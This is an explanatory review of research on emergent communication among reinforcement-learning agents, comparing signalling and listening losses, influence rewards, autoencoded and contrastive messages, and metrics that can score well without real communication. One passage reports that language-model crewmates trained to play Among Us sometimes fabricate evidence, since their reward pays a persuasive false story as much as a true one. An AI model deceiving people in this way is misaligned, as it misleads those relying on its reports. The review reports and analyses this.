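Walking from the end of another tunnel to that point in the rightmost tunnel takes about 34 steps on average, so the median pair's collector went almost straight there. This is good evidence of positive listening, much stronger than the correlations. The test doesn't measure how useful the protocol is, because the constant symbol didn't depend on where the treasure was, and a collector that follows it will often arrive at an empty tunnel. The test also covers only one symbol in each of two pairs.

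### Why agents settle for reporting on one tunnel

Eccles and colleagues say that, with or without the losses, agents often stopped at partial protocols like the median pair's, in which the finder reports on one tunnel and the collector searches the other three by itself.

This is the original deadlock on a smaller scale. Suppose the finder began to use symbol 1 for treasure in tunnel 1 and symbol 3 for treasure in tunnel 2. The new distinction would not increase the reward as long as the collector took both symbols to mean "not tunnel 4". The collector would also gain nothing by responding differently to the two symbols before the finder used them differently.

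*Treasure Hunt* adds a difficulty that the digit task lacks, because the finder must walk to get its information. A finder that waits under the rightmost tunnel knows only whether the treasure is above it. If the treasure is there a quarter of the time, this provides 0.56 nats of information, compared with 1.39 nats for knowing which of the four tunnels holds the treasure. To learn more, the finder has to patrol, and while it is away its reports on the rightmost tunnel go out of date. The pair's reward may well fall before the collector has learned to use the extra reports.

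The two losses give little help at this stage. The speaker's loss trains the choice of messages and does not reward the finder for looking in more places. It also rewards messages that carry information about anything in the finder's history, including its own position, so the messages may vary without being about the treasure. The listener's loss is already low if the collector reacts strongly to the one symbol it understands. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that the losses help agents find some useful protocol but "do not completely solve the joint exploration problem".

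### The social influence reward in the same tasks

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues compared their losses with the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. They tried six weights for the reward, from 0.01 to 10, and also varied the entropy bonuses, but none of the 50 final runs was good. They report that the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence over the listener.

This is probably because the listener ignores the channel at the start, so every symbol has zero influence and the speaker gets the same influence reward whatever it sends. The task reward doesn't depend on the message at that point either, so the two rewards together give the speaker nothing to learn from. The listener's loss acts on the listener directly, so it doesn't need the speaker to have any influence beforehand.

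The *Treasure Hunt* experiments used the version of the reward in which the listener calculates the speaker's influence and the speaker receives the result as a bonus. None of the five weights tried, from 0.01 to 1, gave a significant improvement over agents with a channel and no auxiliary loss. The paper gives no figures for these runs, so it is unclear whether the reward had a small effect or none.

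These results are evidence against using the influence reward to start communication between two agents who share a reward. They are weaker evidence about the games in which Jaques and colleagues found the influence reward useful, because those games had five agents with partly conflicting interests.

### Tuning and the printed settings

Eccles and colleagues tried each candidate setting in five runs. In the digit task they kept the setting with the highest average reward, and in *Treasure Hunt* they kept the one that most often beat the agents without a channel. They then ran the chosen setting 50 times.

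| Setting | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the speaker's loss | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| λ within the speaker's loss | 3 | 3 |
| Target entropy (nats) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Weight of the listener's loss | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Weight of the no-message prediction | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Entropy bonus on actions | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Entropy bonus on messages | 0.03, or 0 with the speaker's loss | 0 |

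(In the digit task, the runs with the social influence reward used bonuses of 0.01 on both actions and messages.)

With only five runs per setting, the search could have missed a setting in which unaided agents sometimes communicate, because a setting that succeeds one time in five will fail in all five runs about a third of the time. In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues looked for such a setting by varying the entropy bonuses on actions and messages together, from 0 to 0.3, but no combination did better than not communicating. The baseline is therefore unlikely to have failed only because of its message bonus of 0.03.

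In *Treasure Hunt*, Eccles and colleagues tuned the network size and the action bonus on agents without a channel, and kept those values everywhere else. They then searched for good weights for each loss, but describe no separate search for agents with a channel and no loss. That difference could favour the losses somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 28% and 94%. For the runs with both losses, they combined the best values from the single-loss runs without a new search, so extra tuning does not explain why these runs did better than those with either loss alone.

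Some entries in the paper's tables of settings seem to be in the wrong columns, which matters to anyone repeating the experiments. The digit table gives a target entropy for the listener's loss, which doesn't use one, and omits it where both losses apply. The *Treasure Hunt* table lists both losses for the runs labelled as using only the speaker's loss, only the speaker's loss for the runs labelled as using only the listener's, and only the listener's loss for the runs labelled as using both. The description of the searches contradicts this table, so its entries are probably misprints, and the values above follow the description.

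The digit task's weight of 0.1 for the speaker's loss may be another misprint, since multiplying it by λ gives a value outside the range searched. With a weight of 0.01, the product would fall within that range, as it does in *Treasure Hunt*, where the product of 0.003 is among the values searched. This can't be confirmed from the paper.

### The reviewers' objections

The three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Eccles and colleagues agreed that the losses improved results in both tasks, but they doubted how much the comparisons proved. One thought the baselines "a bit too outmatched", asked whether ordinary training tricks would have rescued them, and suggested starting the digit task with only a few digits and adding the others gradually. This is reasonable because a pair of agents that had learned to distinguish two digits would already have a working channel when the third was added.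 The published paper includes no such experiment, so the result of zero out of 50 applies to agents that face all ten digits from the start.

Another reviewer asked for comparisons with stronger methods, including RIAL and the influence reward. The setting without an auxiliary loss is already a form of RIAL. The third reviewer's main concern was also the influence reward, and they were surprised that the paper did not compare the two approaches. After reading the reply, this reviewer accepted that the reward did not work in the digit task and raised the score from 6 to 7, but still worried that the *Treasure Hunt* comparison might be left out if it favoured the influence reward. The meta-reviewer encouraged Eccles and colleagues to include that comparison whatever the result. The final paper includes it in a few sentences, without numbers.

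The reviewer who wanted stronger baselines also found some of the results unimpressive, because the losses barely improved the reward among runs that used the channel. The reviewer asked for the average over all runs, which the published table includes and which supports the authors' claim that the main benefit is reliability. The same reviewer asked for a version of the listener's loss that considers only the latest message, which is in the paper's appendix. After the authors replied, this reviewer leaned towards acceptance and raised the score to 6.

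The reviewer who criticised the baselines also raised a more basic doubt about the listener's loss, which was that a change in an agent's strategy does not necessarily mean it is listening, and that an agent can listen well without changing its behaviour. The reviewer considered this a minor concern for such simple tasks. The constant-symbol experiment in *Treasure Hunt* partly addresses it, since the collector went to the tunnel that the symbol normally indicates.

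The objections about scale remain unanswered. Both tasks have more symbols than they need, 20 for ten digits and five for four tunnels, so neither tests what happens when symbols are scarce or number in the thousands. Villanger and Bojesen's later games also had only two agents. Eccles and colleagues list more players and larger channels as questions for future work. More players would be a particular problem for the listener's loss, because its no-message policy leaves out everyone's messages at once. A listener with four speakers could score well by responding to one and ignoring the other three.

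## How the losses compare with other ways of giving messages content

The speaker's loss favours messages that differ between situations, regardless of what the differences convey. Other projects have trained messages on a separate learning task, such as reconstructing what the speaker sees or recognising two views of the same moment. Three of these projects used one or both losses as baselines, in games that Eccles and colleagues did not design.

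### Rebuilding what the speaker saw

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, used the compressed version as the message. Each agent does the following at every step:

1. An image encoder turns what the agent sees into a list of features.
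2. A second network compresses the features into ten binary symbols, which allow 1,024 different messages. The agent broadcasts the result.
3. A decoder, used only in training, tries to recover the features from the message. Training reduces the squared error.
4. The other agents receive the message on the next step, and learn from the task reward how to act on it.

The task reward does not train the choice of message. Each agent has its own networks, and no gradients pass between agents, so they remain independent learners.

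In the coin game, the decoder would have to recover the coin from A or B. It can do this only if the speaker reliably sends different symbols for heads and tails. Constant messages and random messages both leave a large error, and a perfect code leaves none, so the method needs no target entropy. Like the speaker's loss, it scores a code and its reverse equally. It also doesn't directly account for what the listener needs. If the channel is too small for everything the speaker sees, the squared error is lowest when messages encode whatever varies most in the features.

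Lin and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the CIFAR Game, each of two agents sees a photograph from one of ten classes and must name the class of the other's photograph after five steps. In RedBlueDoors, two agents earn 1 point if they open a red door before a blue one, and nothing if they open the blue door first. In FindGoal, three agents search a grid for the same square, and the measure is the number of steps until all three reach it. Only the CIFAR Game requires messages, because a single agent can open both doors in RedBlueDoors and each agent can find the goal alone in FindGoal.

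The averages below are over 10 random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. In two of the rows, agents sent the last hidden layer of their action network, either compressed to fit the discrete channel or in full.

| What the agents send | CIFAR Game (reward) | RedBlueDoors (reward) | FindGoal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 169.0 ± 26.8 |
| Messages learned from reward alone | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 184.8 ± 25.2 |
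| Messages learned from reward and the two losses | 0.142 ± 0.019 | 0.729 ± 0.072 | 158.0 ± 12.3 |
| Hidden layer, squeezed into the channel | 0.129 ± 0.034 | 0.714 ± 0.073 | 160.0 ± 13.0 |
| Hidden layer, in full | 0.346 ± 0.070 | 0.912 ± 0.046 | 111.1 ± 26.1 |
| Autoencoded messages | 0.348 ± 0.041 | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |

The two losses helped most in RedBlueDoors, where they achieved about 70% of the autoencoder's improvement over silent agents. In the CIFAR Game they achieved less than a quarter of that improvement, and in FindGoal their result is hard to distinguish from that of agents with no channel.

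The hidden-layer results make the losses look even weaker. In all three games, an agent that sends a compressed copy of its hidden layer did about as well as an agent trained with both losses, even though it has no objective that rewards signalling or listening. Its messages carry content because the hidden layer already depends on what the agent sees. In the CIFAR Game, the full hidden layer is a much richer message than the autoencoder's but scores no higher. The limit there is probably the agents' ability to recognise photographs or to learn from what they receive, rather than the capacity of the channel.

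Lin and colleagues complain that the losses need a lot of tuning for each task and have limited effect. There is some support for the first criticism, since Eccles and colleagues gave the speaker's loss a weight of 0.1 in one task and 0.001 in the other. But a method that is sensitive to its settings is also easy to underrate as a baseline. Lin and colleagues describe a search over the learning rate and other optimiser settings, but they don't give the weights or target entropy they used for the two losses.

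The channel may also have been a poor fit for the losses. Estimating how often the speaker sends each of 1,024 messages takes far more data than doing so for 20. If Lin and colleagues applied the loss to each binary symbol separately, the target entropy could not have worked as intended, because it needs a choice of more than two symbols. Their results are good evidence that autoencoding is easier to get working, but weaker evidence about how well the two losses could work at best.

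### When reward also trains the speaker

Lin and colleagues tested whether the task reward could improve messages that get their content from autoencoding. They added a message policy that took the autoencoder's output and learned from reward what to send. With this policy, the agents did worse in the CIFAR Game and RedBlueDoors, and about the same in FindGoal. Extending the training to a million iterations did not help, nor did freezing the autoencoder while the message policy learned and then freezing the policy while the autoencoder learned.

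Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward for a message has little to do with what the speaker sees, so it produces gradients that conflict with the rest of the agent's learning. Training both speaking and listening on reward also brings back the joint exploration problem. This is plausible because an untrained message policy sends more or less random symbols, so the listener receives noise even though the autoencoder beneath the policy produces an informative message. With the autoencoder alone, the code eventually stabilizes, and the listener only has to learn what each message predicts. They found that task performance rose sharply only after the reconstruction error had become low enough.

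This result conflicts with the plan behind the two losses, which was to start communication and let the reward improve it. But adding reward to the signalling loss helped in Villanger and Bojesen's discrete game, where the reward and the loss trained the same message policy from the beginning. The harm that Lin and colleagues observed may therefore come from inserting an untrained policy between a good code and the listener, rather than from the reward itself.

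Leaving reward out also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately and may fail in games where they have to choose what to mention.

### Two views of the same moment

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. Lo, Foerster and colleagues applied it to messages in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023). Each agent sees a different part of the same state, so the agents' messages are partial views of that state. The method trains agents to make messages similar if they are sent within a few steps of each other in the same episode, whether by the same agent or by different ones, and to make them different otherwise.

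Each message is a vector of four real numbers, scaled to length 1. For a message m and a related message h, the loss is

ℓ = −ln [exp(m·h/η) / Σ exp(m·k/η)],

where the sum covers every other message k in the batch, including h, and m·h measures similarity. The constant η, set to 0.1, makes small differences in similarity count for more. The full loss averages this over all messages related to m. An agent needs only the messages that it has sent and received, and the task reward does not train its messages.

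Suppose a batch contains one related message and one unrelated message. If m is identical to the related message and has a similarity of 0.5 to the unrelated one, the loss is 0.007. If all three messages are identical, it is 0.69. If m is identical to the unrelated message and has a similarity of 0.5 to the related one, it is 5.0. The loss therefore penalises constant messages, and also random ones, because they would not reliably match their related messages. Eccles and colleagues discourage both with two separate entropy terms in the speaker's loss.

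Lo and colleagues compared the method with only the positive listening loss, one of the two losses that Eccles and colleagues proposed. They left out the signalling loss because their messages were continuous, and extending it to such messages is not straightforward. Villanger and Bojesen published a version of the signalling loss for continuous messages in the same year.

In one of the games, Predator-Prey, four agents have to surround two moving prey, one at a time, without being able to see one another. These are the shares of evaluation episodes with each outcome, over six seeds with ten episodes each:

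| Method | Caught neither | Caught one | Caught both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 36.7% | 15.0% | 48.3% |
| Listening loss | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Gradients through the channel (DIAL) | 63.3% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Autoencoded messages | 41.7% | 6.7% | 51.7% |
| Contrastive messages | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

Agents trained with the listening loss caught both prey in 30 of 60 episodes, compared with 29 for silent agents, but they failed completely more often. Contrastive agents caught both in 40 episodes, which looks better, although six seeds are too few to establish the size of the advantage. In a harder version of FindGoal, where each agent saw only the nine squares around it, agents with the listening loss finished sooner than silent agents but later than contrastive ones.

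It is also unclear whether Lo and colleagues blocked gradients in the listening loss. They gave equal weight to the cross-entropy and the distance between the listener's policies, and their formula does not mark either policy as held constant. Eccles and colleagues block gradients at both points. Without those blocks, equal weights would let a listener in the coin game that ignores every message and guesses at random reach a distance of 0.62. The code may well include the blocks, but the published description does not confirm this.

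Lo and colleagues tested what the messages in FindGoal contained by training a separate classifier to predict from a message which of five regions held the goal. It was right 91% of the time with contrastive messages, 78% with messages from the listening-loss agents and 76% with autoencoded ones, compared with 20% by chance. The contrastive loss suits this game particularly well because the goal stays in one place during an episode and moves between episodes. A speaker that reports the goal's location therefore sends messages that are similar within an episode and different from those in other episodes, which the loss rewards.

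The classifier found as much about the goal's location in the listening-loss agents' messages as in the autoencoded ones, yet autoencoding was the strongest baseline overall. Lo and colleagues think performance depends on whether the agents use the same code. They showed the same observations to each agent and measured how similar their messages were, on a scale where identical messages score 1. In FindGoal, the contrastive agents scored 0.92, the autoencoded agents 0.85 and the listening-loss agents 0.49. Unrelated messages also score well above zero, because every component of a message is positive. With a common code, a listener has to learn only one language instead of one for each partner. Neither of Eccles and colleagues' losses encourages a common code, but that made no difference in their own two tasks, where only one agent at a time had anything useful to say.

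Lo and colleagues also tried additionally training contrastive and autoencoded messages on reward, by letting gradients pass through the channel. This generally made performance worse for both kinds of message, except in FindGoal, where it made little difference.

### A listener that predicts what it will see

*Emergent Communication with World Models* gives the extra learning task to the listener. The listener uses each message to predict what it will see for the rest of the episode, and keeps this prediction, or belief, until the next message arrives. If the listener tends to see a flag in the left corridor after receiving symbol A, it learns to predict that flag when it receives A. The researchers could decode the belief into an image to see what the listener expected.

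This only works if the messages are consistent, and the paper's signalling loss is meant to make them so. One part of the loss is the error in reconstructing the speaker's observation from its message, and Lin and colleagues later used reconstruction too. The other part rewards using all the symbols, as does the first term of Eccles and colleagues' speaker's loss. The method also assumes that the speaker is trustworthy and that objects stay where they are. If the flag moved after the message, the listener would learn to associate the message with the wrong place.

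The paper also gives a variant of the causal influence measure as a possible listening loss. Like Lowe and colleagues' procedure, it weights each possible message by the speaker's probability of sending it. The experiments use this variant only as a measure during training, to show that the listener responds to messages. They do not train a listener on it, so they cannot show whether a loss based on prediction works better than one based on influence.

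The results only modestly support the predicting listener. In the shorter of two mazes, it did about as well as a simpler listener that received the messages directly, while a listener with an ordinary recurrent memory did no better than agents without messages. Each experiment had at least three runs. Performance dropped sharply in the longer maze, which is a particular problem for the predicting listener because it was mainly meant to store information for later use.

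### Speakers with nothing to gain

The methods so far were tested in games where agents benefit from one another's success. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) removes that benefit. In its first game, two agents each choose left or right, and only one of them knows which is correct. Each agent earns 1 point if its own choice is correct and loses 0.1 if it is wrong. The informed agent neither gains nor loses by telling the other.

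Their method treats all the messages together as a summary of the whole state. Each agent tries to reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages, by maximising

J = E[ln P(x|m)] − D(Q(mᵢ|x)‖P(mᵢ)),

where x is the agent's observation, m is the set of all messages, mᵢ is the agent's own message, Q is its message policy, and P(mᵢ) gives every symbol the same probability. Training keeps the other agents' messages fixed, so no gradients pass between agents. If the second term is dropped and each decoder reads only its own agent's message, the method becomes that of Lin and colleagues.

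The second term is an entropy bonus in another form. With K symbols, the divergence from equal probabilities is ln K minus the entropy of the agent's message choice, so the term penalises predictable messages. In the coin game it would exactly cancel the benefit of sending information, given an ideal decoder:

- A perfect code scores 0 for reconstruction and loses 0.693 for predictability.
- A code that is right 90% of the time scores −0.325 and loses 0.368.
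- Random messages score −0.693 and lose nothing.

All three add up to −0.693, so the objective gives a perfect code and noise the same value. The agents in the experiments did learn to communicate, so something else in their design must favour informative messages. A likely candidate is a decoder that predicts each part of an observation separately. If the observation records the coin in two places, the reconstruction term counts it twice, but the penalty counts it once.

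In the experiment, the pair's combined reward came close to the maximum of 2.0, about the same as when both agents saw the answer. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than silent ones, whose expected reward is about 1.45. In a second game, one agent saw where a reward was buried in a four-by-four grid but earned nothing itself, and the other had to dig. The new method again did significantly better than silence or messages learned from reward. In both games, replacing the trained agents' messages with zeros or random symbols caused a large drop in performance, so the listeners were relying on the messages. When Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the first game so that both agents had to be right, messages learned from reward also worked, but training was slower and ended at a lower score.

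The experiments did not compare the method with either loss by Eccles and colleagues or with Lin and colleagues' autoencoder. This matters because the positive signalling loss doesn't depend on the task reward either. It would also encourage the informed agent to send different symbols for left and right, and the other agent could learn from its own reward what the symbols meant. The results therefore show that a speaker can become useful without being rewarded for it, but not that this particular objective is needed. The games also involve no conflict of interest, since the speaker never loses when the listener succeeds.

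### Does a learned codebook make the losses unnecessary?

*AI Mother Tongue* claims that agents with a suitable set of symbols develop communication without biases like the two losses, and it calls such biases over-engineering. Its symbols come from a *vector-quantised autoencoder*, which maps each input to the nearest of a fixed number of learned vectors. The symbol is that vector's position in the list, or *codebook*. Both agents share the same copy of the codebook, which is trained in advance.

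The main experiment is a poor test of the claim because the agents don't need to learn anything from each other's messages. Each agent's first symbol determines whether it cooperates or defects, and training rewards both agents for their combined score. That score is 8 or 10 when both cooperate, depending on the round, 3 or 4 when only one does, and 0 when neither does, so each agent does best by cooperating, whatever the other does and whatever image it sees. After about 200 rounds, the agents settled on repeating a single cooperative code. The paper describes this as the emergence of an efficient language, although the code carries no information because it never changes.

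The paper also reports that agents trained with the method of Eccles and colleagues failed for more than 10,000 rounds, while agents without it succeeded after about 9,000. This would be expected if symbols also determined actions in those runs. The speaker's loss favours using all the symbols equally often, so it would push agents to defect in about half the rounds. Two agents that did so independently would average 4 points a round instead of 9, and would score 0 in a quarter of the rounds. The loss would then penalise the correct action, which is a reason not to use it when messages and actions are the same thing. The result is little evidence of how the loss performs in games where they are separate.

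The codebook agents are also trained with added objectives, including losses for predicting each other's messages and for matching messages to intended actions, as well as an entropy term. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor a test that removes the messages. It also attributes the phrase "communication vacuum equilibrium" to Eccles and colleagues, who do not use it. A shared codebook could still be useful, because its symbols already reflect differences between inputs, but that would need testing in a game where one agent knows something that the other needs.

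### Agents that already share a language

Most of these methods produce a private code. When Lo and colleagues paired agents that had learned in separate runs of FindGoal, every method performed badly. Even contrastive agents averaged 469 steps out of a maximum of 512. Language models avoid this problem because they start with a language that other models and people also use.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates move between rooms to complete tasks, while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote to eject someone. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter. The players were copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained without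 examples of human play.

The method has separate objectives for listening and speaking. Before the discussion and after each message, every crewmate is asked whom it would vote for. The listening loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the crewmate gives to the true imposter. The speaking reward for a message is the change in the sum of p over all living crewmates after that message. With four suspects, a crewmate with no evidence gives each a probability of 0.25. If a message raises the true imposter's probability to 0.5 for two such crewmates and leaves the others unchanged, the speaker's reward is 0.5.

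Both objectives depend on the right answer, which the losses of Eccles and colleagues do not use. Suppose the speaker in the coin game is truthful. A listener that gives the correct side a probability of 0.9 has a listening loss of 0.105, and one that ignores the message has a loss of 0.693. A listener that takes the message to mean the opposite, and gives the correct side a probability of 0.1, has a loss of 2.303, but the positive listening loss would treat it the same as the first. The social influence reward encourages a speaker to change behaviour in any direction, whereas the speaking reward requires a change towards the truth about who the imposter is. The designer must therefore decide in advance what the agents should try to work out, and must know the answer during training. The speaking reward also requires access to the other crewmates' beliefs.

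Even with a shared language, the untrained model won less than 20% of games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the game's outcome raised the win rate, but the agents still struggled to identify the imposter. Even when they started from a model already trained to identify it, they soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate greatly, and adding the speaking reward raised it a little further, to twice that of reinforcement learning alone. These results come from three training runs per method.

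The small effect of the speaking reward shows how a shared language changes the problem. In the digit task, the speaker began with random symbols, and a loss on the speaker alone was enough to start communication. A language model can say something informative before any training, so a listener that learns to use what it hears can benefit immediately. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates trained without the speaking reward already shared their suspicions. But the listening loss also teaches crewmates to draw conclusions from what they have seen themselves, since they vote before anyone has spoken. The comparison does not separate the effect of learning to do this from the effect of learning to listen.

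Models can also lose a shared language during training. Sarkar and colleagues penalised the models for moving too far from the original model's choice of words. When the penalty was too weak, all the models trained by reinforcement learning began to output random tokens within a few iterations, and their performance stopped improving. The models also tended to output game actions in the middle of a discussion. Adding a loss for predicting their next observation largely prevented this and made their messages look more like the game's own descriptions of events.

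When all the crewmates learned together, in some runs they learned to say nothing. The imposter was then the only player that spoke, so the others voted it out. This won nearly every game against the first imposters, but would have failed against an imposter that stayed silent. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate fixed, so that the others had to remain understandable to a partner that did not learn with them. With that change, the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games against imposters trained to beat them.

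The trained crewmates usually named a suspect and offered evidence, such as having seen that player leave the room where the body was. Sometimes they made the evidence up. The speaking reward is for moving other crewmates towards the right suspect, so a false story that does this gets the same reward as a true one.

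## How messages can score well and mean nothing

Two agents can do well on positive signalling, positive listening or both without communicating anything useful. The speaker may report facts irrelevant to the task, or the listener may ignore informative messages or respond to them in ways that don't help.

### Reporting the wrong fact

Suppose the speaker in the coin game also sees a light that is red or blue with equal probability. The colour is independent of the coin and doesn't affect the reward. The speaker now has four equally likely observations but still only two symbols. Of the 16 ways to assign a symbol to each observation, six use A and B equally often. In each of those six, the message carries 0.693 nats of information about what the speaker sees, the maximum for two symbols.

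Only two of these six codes reveal the coin. Two others reveal the colour, and the last two reveal whether the coin and the colour match, for example by using A for red heads and blue tails and B otherwise. A listener that receives A under this code cannot tell how the coin fell unless it can also see the light. The speaker's loss is the same for all six codes, so if nothing else favours one over another, the speaker is twice as likely to settle on a useless code as on a useful one.

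Here are four pairs in the version of the game where the listener has to guess and a right guess earns 1 point:

| Speaker reports | Listener | Information in the message (nats) | L1 distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Follows the message | 0.693 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The colour | Follows the message | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The coin | Always guesses heads | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The coin | Reads the message backwards | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0 |

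The pair that communicates about the colour has perfect scores on both measures and does no better than chance.

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that much of the information about an agent's state doesn't help with the task, so positive signalling is not enough when the channel is limited. The problem would disappear if the coin game had four symbols. A speaker could then reach the maximum of 1.386 nats only by giving each observation its own symbol, and every such code reveals the coin. With three symbols, two observations have to share one. A third of the highest-scoring codes still reveal the coin every time, and the rest reveal it only half the time.

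The problem grows with the number of irrelevant facts. If the speaker sees two coloured lights as well as the coin and has two symbols, 70 codes use the symbols equally often. Only two reveal how the coin landed, 32 let the listener guess right 75% of the time, and 36 leave the listener guessing at chance.

A designer could widen the channel in response, but a large vocabulary can make learning harder. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated walking robots carrying a package together did worse with 256 symbols than with no channel.

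### How the task reward can break the tie

The task reward favours the codes that reveal the coin only if the listener responds to the messages. Suppose the speaker reports the colour with the 89% reliability that its loss favours, and the listener follows the symbols slightly more often than chance. To switch to reporting the coin, the speaker must change its symbol for two of its four observations. Halfway through the switch, its choices for those two observations are completely random, which raises the loss by 0.06. With the digit task's loss weight of 0.1, the task reward overcomes this barrier if the listener follows the symbols at least 53% of the time.

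A listener may respond this much by chance, or because the positive listening loss trains it to. But if passing earns 0.6 points, the listener learns to ignore the colour and pass, so the speaker has no incentive to change its code.

In the digit task, almost every pair trained with the speaker's loss learned to communicate about the digits rather than some irrelevant feature of the handwriting. This suggests that the task reward often does favour relevant features over others that the speaker's loss scores equally. However, the channel in that task was not narrow.

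Even a useful message may not mean what it appears to mean. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which a sender sees two photographs of objects, drawn from about 500 categories, and tells a receiver which one is the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested trained agents on images of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as on photographs. The symbols therefore probably compared simple visual properties of the two images rather than naming the objects. This was enough for the task, but a researcher who relied on correlations between symbols and categories could easily have mistaken the code for a vocabulary of objects.

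### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages that have almost no effect on either agent. They used matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives both agents' payoffs for every combination of actions. The agents' payoffs differed, so their interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, one agent sent a symbol and the other replied with one. Both agents could see all the payoffs and both messages.

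The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 and 10 symbols respectively. Each agent learned with REINFORCE for 250,000 episodes. Its network had two layers shared by all its outputs, then separate output layers, or "heads", for the action and the message.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, speaker consistency was zero. The agents could adapt directly to each other's habits, so a message announcing an action added little. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random each round to make the other agent's action harder to predict.

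Speaker consistency was now well above the level for random messages. In test games with two actions, it was 0.187 nats, compared with 0.001. A plot of the learned policies also showed one agent clearly signalling what it was about to do. By the usual standards of the field, the agents seemed to be communicating.

To find out whether they were, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents under three altered conditions. In one, they scrambled the channel throughout training by replacing each message with a random symbol before either agent saw it. In another, they left the message head untrained. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages. The table shows speaker consistency in nats, with standard errors over ten runs:

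| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 ± 0.040 | 0.510 ± 0.094 | 0.541 ± 0.090 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 ± 0.038 | 0.487 ± 0.051 | 0.597 ± 0.091 |
| Untrained message head | 0.171 ± 0.033 | 0.428 ± 0.025 | 0.686 ± 0.049 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.124 ± 0.011 | 0.020 ± 0.019 |

Scrambling made no clear difference to speaker consistency, even though it kept the agents from learning anything from each other's messages. Rewards also barely changed. In 2×2 games, agents earned 1.43 points a round normally, 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.41 with separate networks.

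### Where the correlation came from

The shared layers explain most of the correlation. To choose the right action, a network has to represent situations that call for different actions in different regions of its last shared layer. The message head divides the same space into messages, so its messages will tend to separate the actions too, even if its weights are random.

Suppose the shared layer has a single unit whose value is +1 when the agent is about to pull a lever left and −1 when it is about to pull it right. An untrained message head might happen to score A above B by the value of this unit. It would then send A 73% of the time before a left pull and 27% of the time before a right pull. If the two pulls are equally common, speaker consistency is already 0.11 nats before the head has learned anything.

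Lowe and colleagues looked for this arrangement by plotting the last hidden layer for 100 random 2×2 games. The games grouped by the agent's action in shared networks, but not in separate message networks. The paper says that speaker consistency "completely disappears" with separate networks, which is roughly right for the 2×2 and 8×8 games. In the 4×4 games it fell only to 0.124, about a quarter of its normal value, and the paper doesn't explain what remained.

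To test why the agents ignored messages that predicted actions, they also trained networks, called *probes*, to predict an agent's action from what the other agent saw. The probes were about as accurate without the message as with it. Since both agents could see both payoff tables, the message mostly repeated what the listener could already work out. In the coin game, by contrast, the speaker has information that the listener cannot get any other way.

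The same pattern appeared when the agents played repeatedly, remembered the previous five rounds and learned with an actor-critic method. Speaker consistency in 2×2 games was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. In this experiment, separate networks also reduced consistency almost to zero in the 4×4 games.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that this could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, but they don't claim that it is common. The agents in *Treasure Hunt* produced both actions and messages from linear layers on top of one memory network, so some of the correlation between the finder's symbols and its own movements could be accidental. This does not undermine the game's override test, which measured the collector's response.

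### Reading the causal influence scores

Lowe and colleagues also measured the causal influence of communication (CIC) over 1,000 test games of each size. The averages were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303. These look large for messages with almost no effect because the minimum possible scores are well above zero. Lowe and colleagues give the scores when changing the message has no effect as 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the three vocabulary sizes.

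The algorithm printed in the paper would not produce this floor. It calculates the mutual information between message and action, which is zero if the action doesn't depend on the message. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The code may have averaged over the messages instead of summing over them to get the overall probability of each action. With M symbols, this would make each probability too small by a factor of M and add exactly ln M to every score.

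Subtracting the floor leaves average influences of about 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats for the 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 games. Influence was within 2% of the floor in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games. Messages may therefore have had some effect in about a tenth of the 2×2 games, but there is no sign in the rewards that the agents benefited.

### What a score is worth after training on it

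Speaker consistency was misleading even though these agents had not been trained for it. Training agents on a measure makes it even weaker evidence of communication, because the training rewards them for scoring well whether or not they communicate.

Suppose half of all trained pairs communicate, and a high signalling score occurs in 90% of those pairs and 10% of the others. A pair with a high score then has a 90% chance of communicating. If the speaker's loss raises the share of high scores among the other pairs to 90% as well, a high score leaves that chance at 50%. The score still helps with debugging, because it shows that the optimiser worked, but it is no longer evidence of whether the agents understand each other.

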